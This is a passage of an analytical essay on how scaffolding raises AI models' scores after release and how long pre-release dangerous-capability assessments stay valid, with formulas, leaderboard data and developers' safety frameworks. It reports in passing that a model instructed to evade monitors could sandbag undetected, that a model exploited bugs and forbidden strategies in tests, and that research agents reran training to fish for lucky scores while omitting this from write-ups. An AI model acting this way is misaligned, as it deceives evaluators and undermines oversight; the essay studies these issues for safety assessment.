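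Better evidence after release can also lower a rating. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology. A randomised trial later tested whether AI models, including GPT-5 in the trial's later stages, helped novices with virology tasks in a real laboratory. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with access to the models completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High capability in biology, where benchmark scores had made it look more dangerous than it was.

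### Test results as lower bounds

In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI wrote that its results on capture-the-flag tests, a kind of hacking exercise, were probably lower bounds and that better scaffolding or elicitation could "substantially increase" them. The section on self-improvement has no such warning, but a more general one at the start of the capability assessment applies to every test that follows, including those on research. OpenAI wrote there that it had tried several elicitation methods, but that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability than it had seen. The cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 contain the same general warning.

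OpenAI listed fewer methods it had tried for its later models. For ChatGPT agent, the list included custom training, for example to create a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentioned only scaffolding and prompting as examples. Refusals matter little on Kaggle tasks, but extra training could also make a model better at long machine learning projects, and there is no sign in the later lists that OpenAI tried this.

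The warning is in tension with the conclusion. A lower bound can show that a model has an ability, but it can't show that the ability is missing unless we also know roughly how much the score could rise with better elicitation. Suppose that High required a score of 60% and a model scored 20%. This would rule out High if better elicitation could add at most 10 points, but not if it could add 50. OpenAI gave no estimate of this possible gain for GPT-5.2's research tests.

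OpenAI treated the same kind of uncertainty differently in cybersecurity, rating GPT-5.4 High without being certain that the model had the relevant abilities. The model had passed all the warning thresholds, so OpenAI could no longer rule those abilities out. In self-improvement, OpenAI considered GPT-5.4's scores low enough to rule out High.

Several results in the cards show how much the test conditions can matter, though all of them come from cybersecurity:

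- **More attempts.** Before its release, ChatGPT agent failed a simple network attack in all 16 attempts. When OpenAI repeated the test for the GPT-5 card, the same model succeeded once in 30. If its true success rate was one in 30, 16 attempts would miss it 58% of the time.
- **Longer memory.** GPT-5.2 scored 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a test of attacks on web applications. OpenAI pointed out that the older model could continue its work after filling its context window. The two models also differ in other ways, so this ability may not explain the whole gap.
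- **More tokens.** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks. Performance was still improving at the limit.

A newer difficulty is that a model may do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being caught. This doesn't show that the model does so unprompted. But if a model did underperform on purpose, a better scaffold wouldn't necessarily reveal its full ability.

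Outside testers face these problems too. METR measured GPT-5.6's time horizon before release and found that the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies unusually often. METR did not consider the measurement robust because the result depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. It relied instead on other test results and incident reports from OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 would not enable fully automated AI research.

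### Whether developers already have better scaffolds

One objection to the idea of post-release growth is that developers may have private scaffolds stronger than any public one, in which case outsiders are only catching up. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 10% but privately reached 50% before release, and outsiders reach 45% a year later. Public scores have risen by 35 points, but outsiders still haven't matched the developer's private result.

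OpenAI uses such a scaffold to produce reference solutions for MLE-Bench Revised, but scores its models without it. For its most open-ended cybersecurity test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 a scaffold that can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days. In the MLE-bench sections, OpenAI mentions nothing comparable for the scored runs. The published research scores may therefore be well below what OpenAI can achieve with the same models.

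For GPT-5, by contrast, some evidence suggests that the agents outsiders built in the two months after release may have gone further than OpenAI had. METR's assessment before that release relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, including one that it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would "drastically improve performance". If that also held for Kaggle competitions, OpenAI had no private result far above the 9%. But the assurance concerned METR's own tests, which consist mainly of software tasks, and it did not rule out smaller improvements that could still be substantial.

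Google is a useful comparison because it has published scaffolds for its own models. Even without Baidu's disputed higher entry, Google's best leaderboard result with Gemini 3 Pro is only 1.3 points above those of two outside teams. Training the model didn't give Google a large advantage in these published results, though Google may have better scaffolds that it hasn't published.

The objection matters less for people outside the company, because a government or a customer reading the card sees only the published score. A later public result is new information to them even if the developer expected it. For the rating itself, the objection's importance depends on whether the people who made the rating had seen the private results. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing two medal rates for each new model on the same competitions, one from its standard test and one from its best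 scaffold.

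## How long a pre-release assessment stays valid

When a developer rules out a dangerous ability before release, it relies on scores from the scaffolds it had at the time. If outsiders later get higher scores from the unchanged model, the conclusion can become false. The *shelf life* of the assessment is the time until that happens.

### A formula for shelf life

If the best score obtained with a model grows at a steady rate after release, the shelf life is

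T = (θ − s) / r

where *s* is the score the developer measured, θ is the score that would have changed its conclusion, and *r* is the yearly growth with that model. All three are in log-odds, since a steady rise in percentage points would eventually pass 100%.

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 20% on a benchmark, and its developer would change its conclusion if the score reached 50%. In log-odds, these scores are −1.39 and 0, a gap of 1.39. Suppose also that the benchmark's record rises by 1.6 log-odds a year, about the pace of the MLE-bench record from October 2024 to February 2026. That rise comes from both newer models and newer scaffolds, but a newer model can't raise an older one's score, so only the scaffolds' share counts towards *r*.

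| Scaffold's assumed share | Growth per year with the model fixed | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.48 | 35 months |
| 45% | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 60% | 0.96 | 17 months |
| 100% | 1.60 | 10 months |

The scaffold probably accounts for between 30% and 64% of the score growth on MLE-bench, so how long a pre-release assessment stays valid is uncertain by a factor of two.

We can also estimate *r* directly from pairs of leaderboard entries that used the same model. The last column applies each rate to the invented example. We left out GPT-5 because its two entries are only ten days apart.

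| Model | Gain in log-odds | Months between entries | Growth per year | Shelf life in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.33 | 7.2 | 0.56 | 30 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.32 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.57 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 6 months |

These rates differ by a factor of five, and the fast ones come from less than three months of data. None of the models gained half of the 1.39 that the example requires. Growth may come in a burst when a good new scaffold appears and then stop, so the score might never reach 50%. The two Gemini rates also use Famou-Agent's disputed entries, although Gemini 3 Pro's rate is almost as high (2.5) without them.

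An assessment stays valid for even less time if the developer tested the model with a weak scaffold. If the best public scaffold would already have scored 29% on release day, 0.5 of the 1.39 is covered before any new work begins. At 0.72 a year, growth covers the rest in 15 months instead of 23.

The rate also depends on how much computation the agent may use. According to *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 article from the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit on computation changes how fast the best models seem to improve. An estimate of *r* from runs with a low limit may therefore be wrong for someone who allows the agent much more computation.

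If stronger models gained less from scaffolds, assessments would stay valid longer with each generation. Starace's results on GAIA are mixed. Hu and colleagues compared ten models in two coding scaffolds, as cited in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), and found that the scaffold made less difference to stronger models when the task was to repair a reported fault, but more when the work was open-ended.

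### Training compute as a common unit

The first general treatment of this problem dates from December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. Besides scaffolds, they covered tools, prompts, ways of choosing between several answers, and fine-tuning, which is a small amount of extra training. Each technique had its own benchmark, so they converted the gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*:

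1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure its score again with the new technique.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

These estimates of how much extra training computation would match the gain from a technique are often only lower bounds, because they draw on existing studies rather than new experiments. In one study of school mathematics problems, a small version of GPT-3 generated 100 answers to each problem and a second model picked the most promising one. This beat a version of GPT-3 that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so matching the technique's gain would take more than a 26-fold increase in training computation.

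In other cases they interpolated to estimate how much extra training computation would match a technique's effect. A better way of training the model that picks the answers raised a mathematics score by 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times as much training computation had raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the technique had the same effect as using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training computation.

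Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved it more than a 20-fold increase would have. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. Some made the model around a hundred times more expensive to run, but a person who needs only a few answers can afford that. Many more people can therefore improve a leading model than can train one.

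The individual figures are unreliable. They come mostly from papers that introduced the techniques, and the researchers had reason to pick favourable benchmarks. A figure can also be high because extra training barely improves the benchmark score, which makes even a small gain look equivalent to an enormous amount of training. One estimate was 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues call some of their figures implausible.

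The method also fails for agents. No amount of training would let a model without a scaffold match an agent on MLE-bench, so step 3 has no answer. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing two scaffolds instead, which we can do with the grid the MARS team published more than two years later. Gemini 2.5 Pro in MARS scored almost 11 points higher than the newer Gemini 3 Pro in AIDE. The better scaffold made more difference on these tasks than the newer model did, but we can't convert that into a factor of training computation without knowing how much was used for each model.

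For safety tests, Davidson and colleagues recommended using the best techniques available, treating the result as a lower bound, and adding a *safety buffer*. With a buffer, protective measures start below the level of ability that causes concern. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and passing half the tasks triggered a warning.

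They could not say how large a buffer should be, because nobody knew how much several techniques add when combined. They expected diminishing returns and proposed looking for a ceiling on the total gain. If that ceiling were below the distance between *s* and θ, the assessment would never expire.

### Forecasts with simple and elaborate scaffolds

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) express the effect of elicitation as a difference in dates. They tested 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, limited to 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. The gap is 1.2 in log-odds, almost as large as the one in the invented example.

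They made their forecasts in two steps. First, they fitted a straight line relating models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to benchmark scores. The low forecast used only results from their plain scaffold, and the high one added the best public results. Cybench, the second benchmark in the table, consists of hacking exercises.

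| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 | 90% reached, low | 90% reached, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

If the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was right, someone who tested only with the plain scaffold would have expected models to reach 90% almost two years later than they would. On Cybench the gap was six months. Pimpale and colleagues think it was smaller there because fewer people had tried to raise the score. A developer could easily mistake a small gap for a sign that scaffolds don't matter on a benchmark.

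For RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, they made only one forecast because METR had put little effort into elicitation. They predicted a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026. The 95% interval for reaching 1 runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for planning.

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was close. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 455* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 93.9% by 4 May 2026. That date is within two months of the high forecast's date for 90% and 20 months before the low forecast's.

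The forecast's success is weaker evidence about released models than it seems, because Claude Mythos Preview was a new model and the forecasts were for the best agent at each date, whatever model it used. Pimpale and colleagues also left out the trend towards models that reason at length before answering, and warned that this might make their dates too late. The high forecast may have been right partly because stronger models made up for slower progress in scaffolds.

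### What the rules require

To use the formula, a developer needs to know the score at which the assessment's conclusion would change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, gives no such score for AI self-improvement. It describes the Critical level as producing a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor how many months count as several. The High level, which compares a model with a mid-career research engineer, is no easier to convert into a medal rate.

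OpenAI ties its assessments to deployments, requiring one for each new model and each significant change to an existing model, such as offering fine-tuning or releasing the weights. Testers should use the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It commits to following new elicitation techniques and reassessing as needed, but sets no fixed interval or numerical margin.

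The first models OpenAI released under this version were o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI judged below High in all three risk areas. Meta's AIRA-dojo later set an MLE-bench record with o3. Under the framework, OpenAI decides for itself whether a result like that warrants new tests.

OpenAI has sometimes left a margin by acting before it was sure. In 2026, after only a few days of new test results, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. A developer that acts as soon as it can't rule out a capability needs less precise estimates of future growth than one that waits for proof.

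An outdated self-improvement rating would mainly affect security. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, reaching High in this area requires stronger security controls but no new limits on users. If better scaffolds raised a released model to High without OpenAI noticing, its weights would have weaker protection than the framework requires.

Anthropic once had a rule that came very close to a time limit on assessments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 called for a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. It could release a model with standard safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds,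 but the policy did not quantify that distance.

The policy changed with version 3.0, under which Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request an outside review of these reports, according to Anthropic's list of changes. Both remain in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Regular reports can capture score growth after release, but only if Anthropic looks for better scaffolds each time instead of repeating the scores from release day.

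Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its 2025 framework replaces these fixed intervals with an alert threshold for each test, set low enough to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round. Under this framework, testers should give the model scaffolding similar to what people are likely to build. In September 2025, the company added protocols for models that could speed up AI research to a destabilising degree.

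The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit of the four about growth after testing. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, for example because of further training, new tools or more computation per answer. For their most capable models, they must do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also leave a safety margin for improvements after the tests and weak elicitation during them, but the code doesn't specify its size. Testers must match the elicitation skills of realistic misusers, so they would find it hard to justify leaving out a strong public scaffold.

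The alarm should go off at a score of θ − rΔ, where θ is the threshold, r is the growth rate and Δ is the time until the next assessment. The margin, rΔ, allows for growth in the score over that time. The table gives the alarm score for a threshold of 50% at three growth rates from the leaderboard.

| Time to next assessment | Growth as with o1-preview (0.56 a year) | As with DeepSeek-R1 (1.3) | As with Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.0) |
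|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 47% | 42% | 32% |
| 6 months | 43% | 34% | 18% |
| 12 months | 36% | 21% | 5% |

If assessments are six months apart, the alarm score could be as high as 43% or would have to be as low as 18%, depending on how fast scores grow after release. A developer can't know that rate in advance for a new model, so the cautious choice is a low alarm score or a short interval between assessments.

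### Whether medals say anything about research

Kaggle competitions test only some of the skills that research needs, so one could object that these findings, even if correct, don't matter for AI self-improvement. On this view, we can't use a rising medal rate to judge how long a conclusion about research ability stays true.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the best evidence for the objection, a test called InnovationEval. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

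On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. The method seems to be a copy of earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them. AIDE has a similar problem when it picks the script with the luckiest validation score, but these agents did it deliberately.

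GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Claude Fable 5 received its full text in another run, but none of them matched the original result. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one.

A separate study supports the same conclusion. Two agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, according to R&D World. Their complaints about weak experiments and unsupported conclusions were specific, though people may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly.

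*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology article about that study, explains why such gaps could matter so much. If AI makes half of a research project a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project takes just over half as long as before. Better scaffolds for the half that AI already does well would hardly speed up the project further.

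A November 2026 study from Meta, *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026), is evidence against the objection. Engineers there used an agent on a product instead of a benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the system that ranks search suggestions on a platform with over a billion requests a day. In each round, the model looked for ideas in the literature and chose seven changes. The scaffold had the model write the code for all seven and trained the resulting rankers in parallel, along with an eighth run to measure random variation.

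Over 31 days the agent tested 1,097 changes and kept 325. In a test on live users, the final system increased the number of searches by 0.23% (95% confidence interval ±0.15). It also made results appear more slowly, a drawback the agent had not been told to consider. Several changes used designs that were known elsewhere but that Meta's team had never tried.

The live test is strong evidence. The 325 accepted changes are weaker evidence, because a change had to beat the comparison run by only about the average difference between two identical runs. If those differences are normally distributed, about 21% of changes with no effect would pass, and the agent's acceptance rate was 29.6%. Li and colleagues treat the acceptances as steps in a search, not as findings.

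The study tested only one model, so it can't support its summary's claim that the design of the loop is "just as critical" as a stronger model. It does show how much the results changed while the model stayed the same. An earlier version of the agent gave the model its entire history of experiments, and 33.8% of the model's edits were malformed. When the agent instead gave it a structured summary and a list of failed ideas, only 0.8% were. The acceptance rate nearly doubled, from 15.6%, but the two versions also had different goals and budgets.

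The two sets of results are compatible. Meta's agent improved an existing system towards a goal chosen by engineers, who stepped in when it got stuck, for instance after it failed eight times in a row to tune the optimiser. It also used about 360,000 GPU-hours, 120 times as many as each agent had in InnovationEval. This is Kaggle-type work on an industrial scale, and the skills that win Kaggle medals evidently carry over to it.

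The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, falls somewhere in between. METR (2026) counted four records between late 2025 and early 2026 that were credited to an AI agent alongside a person. Outside teams had built all four agents for machine learning research, not as general coding assistants. METR judged the improvements real but not deep.

The objection therefore holds for invention but not for engineering. OpenAI's High level concerns the abilities of a research engineer, whose job includes a good deal of the work that Meta's agent did, so growth in medal rates is relevant evidence for that part of the conclusion. InnovationEval covers a single technique, and its low scores are lower bounds, like any others. Owen and Bye expect them to rise because recent models already do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

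### Restricting a model after release

The other objection is that an assessment doesn't need to last if the developer can act when it expires. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every request. It can block dangerous uses, limit how often people call the model, or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. Davidson and colleagues accepted that developers who monitor their models this way may need smaller buffers.

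This argument is good for hosted models, but it has some gaps. The developer has to notice the growth, which is harder because requests from a scaffold that has a model write and debug code look much like ordinary programming. People may also have used the new ability before the developer restricts it. A company may not want to restrict a product that its customers depend on, especially while competitors sell something similar. The critique of OpenAI's red line points out that the *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

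The argument fails for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run themselves. The developer can't see how people use their copies and can't take the copies back. Users can also fine-tune the model, which can raise its score and can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Users can fine-tune a hosted model only if the developer allows it.

Open models are strong enough for this to matter. ScienceFlow scored 70.2% on MLE-bench, one of the highest published medal rates, using a model from DeepSeek, which releases its models' weights. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the open model GLM 5.3 had written working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model identified the vulnerabilities from fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM's developer can't withdraw the model in response to that result.

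A margin for an open model therefore has to cover all the growth that occurs while people still use it. With growth of 0.72 a year and a threshold of 50%, a hosted model that the developer reassesses every six months needs an alarm at 41%. An open model that stays in use for three years needs an alarm at 10%.

An old open model that reaches the threshold could still add danger even if newer models have passed it by then. Its abilities may add little to theirs, but the newer models may be hosted with safeguards, and the old one will still be available without them.
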